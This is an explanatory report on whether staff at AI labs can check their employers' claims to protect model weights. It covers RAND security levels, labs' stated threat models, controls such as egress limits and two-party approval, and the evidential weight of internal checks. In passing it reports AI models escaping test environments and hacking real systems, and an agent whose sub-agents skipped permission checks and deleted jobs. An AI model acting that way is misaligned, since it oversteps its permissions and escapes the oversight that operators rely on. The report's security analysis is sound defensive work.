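# Can AI lab staff check whether their employer's security claims are true?

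## What does an AI lab claim when it says its models are secure?

A security claim is a public statement by an AI company that its measures protect its models against certain kinds of attacker. Since 2023, AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have made such claims in published safety policies, which describe the dangers they expect from their models and the precautions they take. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Eleven of the policies include measures against model theft. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a policy. Outsiders can test little of what the companies write about security, and most of the people who could know whether a claim is true work for the company that made it.

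An AI model consists largely of its weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, so a thief could steal the model by copying the files that contain them. Weights are an attractive target because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief would need only computers and the model's architecture (the design of its network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

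Theft also ends the lab's control over how the model is used. Customers normally reach a model through the lab's servers, where the lab can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines without these controls, and the lab cannot retrieve it. RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and counts at least one of these leaks as the permanent loss of a leading model. If future models could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, their theft would put the public at risk as well as the company.

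No defence stops everyone, so security engineers start from a threat model, which lists the attackers and methods that a defence is meant to withstand. If an attacker who isn't on the list succeeds, the defence has not failed by its own standard, so anyone who wants to check a security claim has to read the threat model before examining the defences.

### The parts of a claim

A complete security claim specifies what is protected, against whom, how well and as of what date. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made such a claim in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 Security Standard with its new model Claude Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, required this standard for certain models. Under the standard, the company would be "highly protected" against "most" attackers' attempts to steal the model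 weights. This claim is fairly complete by the industry's standards, but each part of it leaves room for doubt.

"Our models are secure" could refer to the weights, the research behind them or the service that customers use, and a lab may protect these quite differently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treated a lab's techniques and design know-how as a separate asset. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, whereas know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. The researchers wrote that an organisation might reasonably aim for the fourth of RAND's five security levels for its weights and only the second for its know-how.

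People can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), nobody accessed the weights. A security claim that covered only weight theft was therefore still true after the incident, even though outsiders had been using a model without permission.

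AI labs now use "security" to mean containing their models as well as preventing theft. They began doing so after models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), monitoring the model's behaviour and protecting against misuse. Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model also concerned misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Progress on these problems is welcome, but it doesn't show whether someone could steal the model's weights.

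Descriptions of attackers tend to sound more exact than they are. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". An engineer who steals the weights for money is a non-state attacker, and may well be a sophisticated one, but the policy behind the announcement excludes "sophisticated insiders", an exclusion Anthropic had broadened that same month. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, and Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Readers of the policy disagree about whether this includes staff at the cloud companies whose machines run the models. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought Anthropic was promising protection against more attackers than the policy covered.

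Anthropic did not quantify "highly" or "most", so its claim is hard to confirm or refute. A well-protected company can still have a weakness, and a year without a known theft may mean only that capable thieves did not try or were not noticed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July and still listed by the company as current in December, is even more cautious. In it, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It expects to keep meeting the criteria it recommends to the industry for models at this level of danger, but writes that it cannot make guarantees because attackers keep adapting.

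A security claim can also become outdated as attackers learn, engineers rebuild systems, and companies revise the documents that define its terms. Anthropic describes its protections in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. Each report describes the situation on a stated date, up to 30 days before publication. The company promises either to keep its later practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. An employee who finds a control missing in November therefore hasn't shown that the August report was false, because the control may have been there in August. The meaning of "ASL-3" has also become harder to look up. Earlier versions of the policy defined the AI Safety Levels with lists of required controls. In version 3.4, Anthropic keeps the term for its existing protections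 but gives no such list, saying that fixed lists had proved too rigid for planning future levels. To find out what "ASL-3" means today, a reader has to check the older policy or the Risk Reports.

### The RAND security levels

Labs' security claims are hard to compare because each lab chooses its own words. The nearest thing to a common scale is the set of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and each level describes a set of defences that would probably stop one class.

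| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
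| SL5 | The most capable state organisations in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND points out that the classes mark thresholds on a continuum, and real attackers will fall between them. Insiders first appear at SL3, alongside organised crime. Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar names, because Anthropic leaves out the insiders whose access would be most useful to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about research insights, concluded that companies might need a government's help with some measures at the two highest levels.

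The scale gives a lab and its critics a shared vocabulary. To determine which level a lab has reached, somebody has to compare its actual defences (its security posture) with RAND's description, and in most cases the lab does this itself.

### What four developers claim

Anthropic gives the most detail about which attackers it expects to stop. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes an appendix on weight security, it says its protections address cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand those attackers. It also lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its network.

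Version 3.4 of the policy includes a column of recommendations for the whole industry, in which Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with" RAND SL4 once models can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. For research automation, it also recommends preventing even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, from gaining significant power to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, and the mention of SL4 is not a description of its own defences.

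OpenAI is much less specific. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, requires "appropriate security controls" for models that reach a High level of dangerous capability. OpenAI decides what counts as appropriate, and it does not rank attackers or specify which ones it can and cannot stop. The framework may also change soon. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the higher, Critical threshold for hacking ability, at which the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

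Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its third version, from 2025, defines thresholds of dangerous capability and recommends a RAND level for each. It recommends SL2 for models that could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. In 2025 the company said that it had SL2 in place. By RAND's table, this is a modest claim. It covers a lone professional looking for an easy target, but not a crime syndicate, a disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence service. It is also easy to believe, though Google DeepMind published little to support it.

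xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the boldest statement of the four in its Risk Management Framework of 2025. It said that its security was sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. States are out of scope by implication. Nothing in the phrase leaves out criminals with a million dollars to spend, or xAI's own engineers, so on a literal reading xAI claims protection against insiders that Anthropic, with a far longer account of its defences, expressly disclaims. xAI offered no public argument that it had achieved this.

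These differences affect whether staff can show that a claim is false. An xAI engineer who learned that a single colleague could copy the weights unnoticed would have strong evidence against the company's claim. At Anthropic, the same discovery might not contradict the claim if the colleague belonged to the excluded group. At OpenAI, it would be hard to say what the discovery contradicted. Anthropic deserves credit for stating its exclusions openly, and most readers will learn more from its account than from an assurance without details. But each time a lab excludes an attacker from its claim, its staff lose a way to show that the claim is wrong.

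### Who can check

Labs reasonably object to the obvious remedy of showing outsiders their defences, because the same details would help an attacker. A published list of which servers hold the weights, which alarms cover them and which gaps remain open would save a thief months of work. RAND accepts that labs have information about their security that they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from its Risk Reports for several reasons, including legal duties, trade secrets and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. In the August report, the company removed its caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, and described certain weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents only in the unredacted version.

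Secrecy of this kind protects strong and weak defences equally well, so the public cannot tell which a lab has. RAND has pointed out that when a lab's security affects people far beyond the company, one internal team's idiosyncratic view can have very wide consequences. Someone other than that team therefore has to check the lab's security.

Many large companies formally assign checking to an internal audit unit. Its members are employees, but the unit is separate from the teams it examines and has a written mandate, a right to see records and usually a direct line to the board. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy, but doesn't specify that a separate unit of this kind will do it.

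An outside auditor examines the company against an agreed standard and within an agreed scope, which can be narrow. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether the results were good. Other outside reviewers work from documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, relied solely on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They assessed the danger from misaligned AI systems, not the company's defences against theft. Johnson reports that in November 2026 Anthropic embedded METR and two other organisations in the company with "employee-like access" to its models, which is different from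 access to the systems that guard the models' weights.

Ordinary technical staff, such as the engineers who run the servers, the researchers who load the weights for an experiment and the people who approve access requests, are auditors only in an informal sense. Nobody has appointed them to check anything, they have no standard to apply and no right to demand another team's records, and they depend on the company for their salary. Many see only a small part of the system and could easily mistake its faults or strengths for those of the whole company. But they observe the defences at work every day, including when no auditor is visiting. Some can also compare the public account with a fuller one, because Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance.

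An employee of this kind who reads the company's latest statement that its models are secure knows more than the public about the asset, the attackers, the degree of protection and the date. Which parts of the claim can that employee confirm or refute?

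## How can an engineer check a security claim from inside?

An engineer can compare the controls a company lists in public with what happens at work, but cannot measure whether model weights are "highly protected". Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls, according to the security blog's commentary of the same title: egress limits, two-party approval, software allowlisting, hardware security keys, device authorisation, restrictions on cloud storage locations, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, network segmentation, central monitoring, and rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic had listed the same ten in its February 2026 Risk Report, with a sentence or two on the purpose of each.

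Some of these descriptions are easier to refute than others. In February Anthropic wrote that only pre-approved software can run on employee devices. One unapproved program running on one laptop would disprove that, though no number of blocked programs would prove it. The egress limits are described more loosely, only as making copying the weights slower and easier to detect. Almost any limit would fit that description, including one too weak to prevent a theft. All of these descriptions apply only up to the report's coverage date. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document by the blogger thezvi, gives that date as 15 July.

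The list also covers only some of the controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which introduced the ASL-3 measures, described a few examples from more than 100 new controls. Engineers can see some of the unlisted ones every day, such as the requirement to cryptographically sign changes to certain code. A fault in an unlisted control might weaken the company's overall claim without contradicting anything in the August list.

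The redacted caveats are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic marked only one redaction in its February list, in a footnote on two-party approval. In August, it redacted caveats on six controls without identifying which controls they were. The August report's contents page mentions a change in the scope of redactions since the previous report, so the increase may reflect new editorial rules rather than weaker controls.

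Hidden caveats make it hard for an engineer to tell a broken control from a known exception. Suppose an engineer notices an automated job reading weights without a second person's approval. This looks like a breach of two-party approval, but one of the missing caveats might exempt automated jobs. To find out, the engineer would need the fuller version of the report, which some staff can read. Anthropic did have exceptions at the start. In May 2025 it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. An exception that nobody has recorded is much stronger evidence that the company's account is wrong than one the security team has recorded and plans to close.

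### The main controls in daily work

**Two-party approval** should prevent one person, or a thief using one person's account, from reaching the model weights alone. As Anthropic described it in 2025, an employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and obtains a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission later expires automatically. If the control works, engineers who handle weights will have to wait for a colleague's approval, answer other people's requests and reapply when their own access expires. A request that succeeds without an approver, or a permission that still works after it should have expired, would contradict Anthropic's description.

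The engineer sees that someone approved the request but usually can't tell how carefully, because an approver who accepts every request leaves the same record as one who reads each justification. The engineer may also miss accounts with standing access, because their holders may not need to make requests. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Nearly two years later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported "reducing" the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It gave no count, and an engineer can't work out how many accounts remain from the status of one.

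**Software allowlisting** stops a computer from running any program the company has not approved, so it should block malware however it arrives. An engineer would notice the control when a newly downloaded tool would not start without approval. If the tool ran normally, that would count against the claim, once the engineer had checked that it was not already approved. Most staff cannot see how strictly the company reviews additions to the list. In 2025, Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The February description covers employee devices, so a test on a laptop provides no evidence about the servers that store the model weights.

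**Hardware security keys** protect against fake login pages. The key responds only to the genuine site, so an employee fooled by a fake one has nothing useful to give away. This is probably the easiest of the ten controls to observe, since every login to a sensitive system should require the key. A system that accepted a password alone would be a clear counterexample. Engineers are less likely to know what happens when somebody loses a key, or how automated accounts log in without a person to touch one. Keys also do little against insiders, who already have valid keys.

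Checking egress limits requires a calculation, shown below. The other six controls leave the following traces. Their purposes come from Anthropic's February report, and the rest is inference from how such controls normally work.

| Control | Purpose | What an engineer would see if it held | What would contradict it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device authorisation | Only approved, company-managed machines can log in to systems that contain weights | A new laptop fails to connect until the company enrols it | A personal laptop connects | Whether an approved machine already carries malware |
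| Cloud storage restrictions | Weights stay in storage that the company controls | Attempts to save to an outside location fail | Weights turn up in an unapproved location | Storage that the engineer's account cannot list |
| Hourly re-authentication | Stolen credentials are useful only briefly | Privileged sessions end after an hour | One session lasts all afternoon | How long other people's sessions last |
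| Network segmentation | An intruder in one system cannot easily reach a more sensitive one | Ordinary development machines have no connection to guarded systems | A test machine connects to a guarded system | Connections between parts of the network that the engineer never uses |
| Central monitoring | Security staff find suspicious patterns quickly | Security staff ask about unusual but legitimate work | A conspicuous event draws no response | Alarm rules, missed events and response times |
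| Network source rules | Stolen credentials fail on an attacker's own network | Sensitive operations fail outside approved locations | The same operation succeeds from a hotel | Exceptions for other teams and services |

Most of these signs are inconveniences, so a researcher who never waits for an approval, loses a session or has a download blocked has some reason to doubt the security claim, though the job may just not involve anything sensitive. The evidence on monitoring is the weakest in the table, because if nobody asks about a strange event, the security team may have missed it or looked into it and found it harmless.

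### How an egress limit works

A thief with access to the weights still has to move them out of the company's network, and the files are very large. An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave, so that copying the weights takes long enough for someone to notice and stop it. In 2025 Anthropic called this control more unusual and experimental than its other security controls.

The time needed to copy files out is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" but has published neither their exact size nor its rate limit, so the figures here are invented. Copying two terabytes would take about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second and about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

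Neither figure is enough to tell whether the weights are safe. If the security team stops the transfer after one day, the thief has 43% of the files at the higher limit and 4% at the lower. If the team needs a month, the thief has everything in both cases. The control works only if the team notices and stops the transfer before the copying finishes, so the limit has to be lower than the size of the files divided by the time the team needs to do both.

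Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. To keep two terabytes from leaving in that time, the limit on outgoing traffic would have to be below about 0.35 megabytes a second. This comparison is probably too harsh, because the 67 days are the time to containment, not detection, and an alarm on outgoing traffic could go off within minutes. But it shows how much depends on a number that the public doesn't have.

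An engineer can observe part of the control, because large transfers out of a guarded environment should be slow or fail. Anthropic also said in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a new job that needs an outside service should fail until someone permits the connection. If such a job sent out large amounts of data at full speed without permission, the engineer would have found a gap. However, the engineer can't tell from the speed of a single transfer what the limit is for the whole environment, or from a working limit whether anyone is watching the traffic.

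Most engineers cannot see the detection time. Only people who run the alarms or have tested them might know it. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, and presumably only some of them handled alarms of this kind. At that time, Anthropic described its egress limits as "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough, over time, that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult, which implied that they were not yet that low. The February 2026 description omitted the word "preliminary" but still included no rate or response time.

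Other incidents at Anthropic give some reason not to assume that the company will detect every problem. The August report describes one in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions. In another case, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, and the company learned of this only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, later sent a letter asking whether the company could confirm that there were no others.

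Neither case involved stolen weights, and Anthropic says its internal security was not a factor in the second, which happened in an outside company's test environment. The alarms around the weights may be much better. A company-wide security effort that began in April 2026 also expanded Anthropic's monitoring of individual machines. Still, engineers who worked near these systems before the discoveries would have had little reason to report a problem.

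### Why finding nothing proves little

A simple probability calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why a gap is much stronger evidence than a clean check. Suppose an engineer initially thinks a security claim is 60% likely to be true. If it is true, a check has a 2% chance of turning up an apparent gap, because people sometimes misread a permission or overlook a legitimate exception. If it is false, the chance is only 30%, because the engineer can't see most of the system.

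Suppose there are 1,000 claims of this kind, of which 600 are true and 400 false. The engineer finds an apparent gap in 12 of the true claims and 120 of the false ones, so finding a gap lowers the probability that a claim is true from 60% to about 9% (12 of 132). The engineer finds nothing in the other 588 true claims and 280 false ones, so finding nothing raises the probability only to about 68% (588 of 868).

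The 30% chance of noticing a problem depends on the control. It might be much higher for hardware keys, because a missing key prompt is hard to overlook. It would be close to zero for detection time. If an engineer had only a 3% chance of noticing that alarms were too slow, a clean check would leave the probability at about 60%. An employee's honest report of having seen no problem with detection would therefore add almost no evidence about it.

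More checkers help a lot if their findings are independent. Each has a 70% chance of missing the gap in a false claim, so ten checkers would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If all ten found nothing, the claim would be about 98% likely to be true.

Real colleagues are not independent in this way. They often have the same permissions and look at the same dashboards, and their beliefs about the rest of the company may come from the same briefing. If a fault lies in a system that none of them can open, the tenth engineer will miss it for the same reason as the first. Suppose that half of all false claims are false because of a fault in such a system, and that each engineer has a 60% chance of noticing a fault anywhere else. Each engineer still finds a gap in 30% of false claims, as before, but ten together find one in only half of them, and a hundred would do no better. If all ten find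 nothing, the claim is about 71% likely to be true, barely more than after a single clean check.

Anthropic has had a fault of this kind, though it affected misuse controls rather than weight security. According to the security blog, traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that block dangerous biological content from May 2025 to April 2026. This involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone who checked those records would have found nothing wrong. thezvi points to a similar case in which filters on training data stayed misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

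A few engineers with different jobs can check a security claim better than a large number from one team. Someone who runs the network, someone who approves access and someone who works with the cloud suppliers will miss different things. Asking them separately also helps, since people who have already heard a colleague's reassuring answer may look less carefully.

Having more checkers also produces more false alarms. With ten independent checkers, there is an 18% chance that at least one reports an apparent gap in a true claim. A single report therefore needs examination, and checking the log is better than counting how many colleagues disagree, because they may never have used the system. If the log shows that somebody reached the weights without an approver, and the security team knows of no exception that would explain it, the control failed on that occasion.

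### What staff cannot judge

Even an engineer with a complete view of the company's systems couldn't test some parts of the claim, most obviously the strength of the attackers. The engineer can see whether colleagues install security updates promptly, but not which unknown software flaws a foreign intelligence service has collected or whether it has chosen to use them. Anthropic excludes from its claim the strongest state attackers, as well as non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks. In February it estimated that there were about ten such non-state groups. Staff can't check that estimate from inside the company, although the promise of protection against "most" attackers depends partly on how many there are in each class.

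Compartmentalization also limits what each employee can check. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 included several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that would let people work without direct access to the weights. These precautions are sensible, but as a company improves its security this way, fewer of its staff will be able to vouch for it from experience. A researcher whose account cannot open the weight store has good evidence that the restriction applies to that account, but no evidence about what happens inside the store.

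The third gap is at the suppliers. In February Anthropic was offering its main commercial models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and it had versions for US national security customers on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. Its 2025 document requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, protections against insiders and approval for access. The August report acknowledges that the attack surface is growing as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity. An Anthropic engineer might read the requirement, or see a partner's certificate, without learning who can enter a particular machine room. To find out, the engineer would have to rely on the supplier's own statements, or on someone with permission to inspect its premises.

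### Observation and unauthorised testing

The checks described so far use access that engineers already have for their work. An engineer may notice that a session hasn't expired, read a log that the job gives permission to read, or ask the owner of a control how it works. Deliberately trying to defeat a control is a test and needs permission, even if the engineer only wants to know whether the control works. For example, an engineer whose work leads to a folder that should have been closed has made an observation, but trying one folder after another to see which will open is a test.

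One reason for the difference is that the security team can see what people do but not why. An employee who requests weights under a pretext, or tries to copy a large file past the egress limit, leaves the same traces as a thief would. Some defences depend on treating every such trace as hostile. The plans of October 2024 included decoys, including fake model weights, which set off an alarm when somebody accesses them. Decoys give reliable warnings because nobody has a legitimate reason to access them. If curious staff sometimes did, the security team would have to work out whether each alarm was serious, and might respond more slowly to a real one.

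A test can also do damage. An engineer who gets around a control may leave it open for somebody else, or interrupt work on a system that other teams depend on. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, and a well-meaning employee could make the same mistake.

An engineer who tests security without permission also takes a personal risk. Employers commonly forbid staff to bypass security measures, and may dismiss someone who does so even if the test reveals a real weakness. Many countries also make it a crime to enter all or part of a computer system without authorisation. A staff account does not necessarily authorise its holder to enter every system it can reach, and a good motive does not replace permission. Whether a particular test is a crime depends on the country, the employer's rules and what the engineer does, so an engineer who is unsure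 needs legal advice before acting.

Some companies authorise employees to attack their systems in planned exercises, and an engineer with that permission can test a control directly. Without it, an engineer can still ask the security team questions that would be risky to answer by experiment. For the egress limit, the most useful question is when the team last tested the alarm and how many minutes passed before a person responded. The team may have good reasons to keep the answer confidential, but asking doesn't interfere with the control, and a team that has never measured the response time can say so without helping an attacker much.

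## What can staff still test when insiders are left out of the threat model?

An engineer who finds a security gap still has to show that it contradicts a company claim. In May 2025 this became harder at Anthropic for gaps that only an insider could use. On 14 May, eight days before activating the ASL-3 Security Standard with Claude Opus 4, the company removed the insiders with the closest access to model weights from the standard's threat model. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote in its public log of policy updates, and published its reasons and a comparison of the old and new text.

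### What changed in May 2025

Anthropic made the change in a footnote to "internal employees", one of the groups it listed as attackers that ASL-3 should stop. The listed groups stayed the same: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

In the March 2025 version of the footnote, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under a government's control. In the May version, it promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined basic risk as risk from insiders without access to "systems that process model weights", and sophisticated risk as risk from insiders who have permanent access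 or can request temporary access.

| Insider | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it | Covered | Covered, as "basic" risk |
| Has access or can request it, and acts alone or for criminals | Covered, as part of "most" insider risk | Excluded |
| Works for a state but is not highly sophisticated | Unclear | Excluded |
| Works for a state and is highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

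The third row is unclear because the March policy separately excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising an insider. The change therefore made little difference for spies and mattered most for employees with access who might steal the weights for money, out of conviction or for a competitor.

In these definitions, "sophisticated" describes a person's access, not their skill, so a talented hacker in the finance department is a basic insider, while a researcher who knows little about security but can request access is a sophisticated one. The definitions also overlap, because an engineer who could request access but doesn't have it today fits both, though Anthropic presumably meant to exclude them.

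Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered or explain what it means for a system to "process" weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who criticised the change the day after ASL-3 took effect, guessed that the exclusion might cover everyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff.

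### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not justify protection against these insiders. One danger was that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this would require many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also thought the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much.

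The other danger was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Here the company mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons. But he pointed out that somebody might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who wanted weapons. He also thought that a stolen model could speed up research by less careful or hostile developers. And ASL-3 had to remain adequate until models reached the next threshold, which was very high. For AI research, Anthropic had set that threshold at a pace of progress that would fit two average years into one.

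The objection about the next threshold seems the strongest, because Anthropic's reasons apply better to a model that has only just begun to need ASL-3 than to one that is about to need stronger protections.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance with its own policy before the change. He had no direct evidence for this beyond the timing, and he offered innocent explanations, for example that the company had met the stricter standard for a while with measures too burdensome to keep up. The policy allowed temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. An employee who knew which controls protected the weights in early May, and against whom, might have been able to.

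### Imagining a theft

Greenblatt wrote that one of the easiest ways for staff to judge security is for those who understand it to think about how easily they could steal the weights. They don't need to know anything about criminals or foreign intelligence services, because they are imagining a thief with their own knowledge and permissions. They also don't need authorisation, because they only think about the theft and don't attempt it. Colleagues can judge the argument by considering what they could do themselves.

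If the company doesn't aim to stop these employees, a worrying answer no longer shows that it has broken a promise. An engineer could have reported the gap as possible noncompliance before the change, but afterwards the security team could agree that the gap existed and reply that the standard did not cover it.

In the earlier probability example, finding an apparent gap lowered the chance that a claim was true from 60% to about 9%. Suppose instead that only insiders excluded from the threat model can exploit the gap. Many companies with a true claim will have such gaps, because they never promised to close them. We might therefore put the chance of finding one at 25% if the claim is true, instead of 2%, and keep it at 30% if the claim is false. Of 1,000 claims, 150 of the 600 true ones and 120 of the 400 false ones would have the gap. Finding it would lower the chance that the claim is true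 from 60% to only about 56% (150 of 270).

A clean check is just as uninformative, raising the probability to about 62% (450 of 730). The engineer would need to find about 15 independent gaps of this kind to learn as much as from one gap in the earlier example.

The comparison probably makes the old wording look too easy to test. Anthropic had promised only to mitigate "most" insider risk, so finding one employee who could steal the weights would not necessarily have disproved the claim. If 10% of true claims under the old wording had such a gap, finding one would have lowered the probability that the claim was true to about 33%. Greenblatt's argument still holds with these numbers, but staff lose less of their ability to test the claim.

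Imagined thefts also tend to look easier than real ones. Engineers know what their accounts can open, but most can't see the alarms, so they may imagine getting away with a theft that the security team would stop within minutes. This was equally true before the change.

Employees without access to weight systems can still test the claim, because the standard covers them. If a recruiter could open a store of model weights with an ordinary account, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's claim. But these employees are the least likely to understand the systems or come across a security gap while doing their jobs.

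Even this test depends on what "access" means. Read literally, the word makes the recruiter a sophisticated insider, whom the standard excludes, because the recruiter now has access to a system that processes weights. No control could then fail against ordinary staff, because anyone who got past it would join the excluded group. The definition makes sense only if "access" means access the company meant to give.

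Leaving insiders out of the threat model limits what Anthropic promises, but its actual defences against them may be better than the promise. Its October 2024 plans included a programme to manage insider threats, and attacks by simulated insiders that outside specialists would carry out. An engineer who reports a gap in these defences may well get it fixed, even though the gap is weak evidence about whether the public claim is true.

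### When an outsider uses an insider's account

Some gaps in protection against insiders still count against the claim, because outside criminals often work through a hacked employee's account. Greenblatt made this point about Anthropic, which had promised protection against organised cybercrime. He doubted that it could be "highly protected" from such groups if it did not defend against the access that much of its technical staff had.

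The wording of the policy supports him. Anthropic excluded risk "from an insider" with access, which covers an engineer who takes a bribe from a criminal group. If the group hacks the engineer's account instead, the engineer is a victim and the attacker is still an outside criminal. Anthropic also excluded insiders compromised by a state, but it made no similar exclusion for people hacked by criminals.

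An engineer who finds a gap should therefore ask whether an outsider who had taken over an employee's account could use it too. Most outsiders may be unable to use a gap that requires the employee's own security key and laptop. A missing second approval is more worrying, because that control should stop both insiders and outsiders. The engineer can often work this out from the design of the controls, or by asking the security team, without trying to exploit the gap.

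Finding out whether a criminal with a hacked account could use the gap can restore much of the evidence lost when insiders are left out. Suppose that 5% of true claims have a gap such a criminal could use, compared with 30% of false ones. If 600 of 1,000 claims are true, 30 true claims and 120 false ones would have such a gap, so finding one lowers the probability that a claim is true from 60% to 20%. The engineer may have found the same fault as before, but can now connect it to an attacker Anthropic has promised to stop.

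### Are cloud providers' staff insiders?

The footnote also left open whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this question in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised to stop corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, that company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and it is extremely difficult to protect a machine from someone with that access. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

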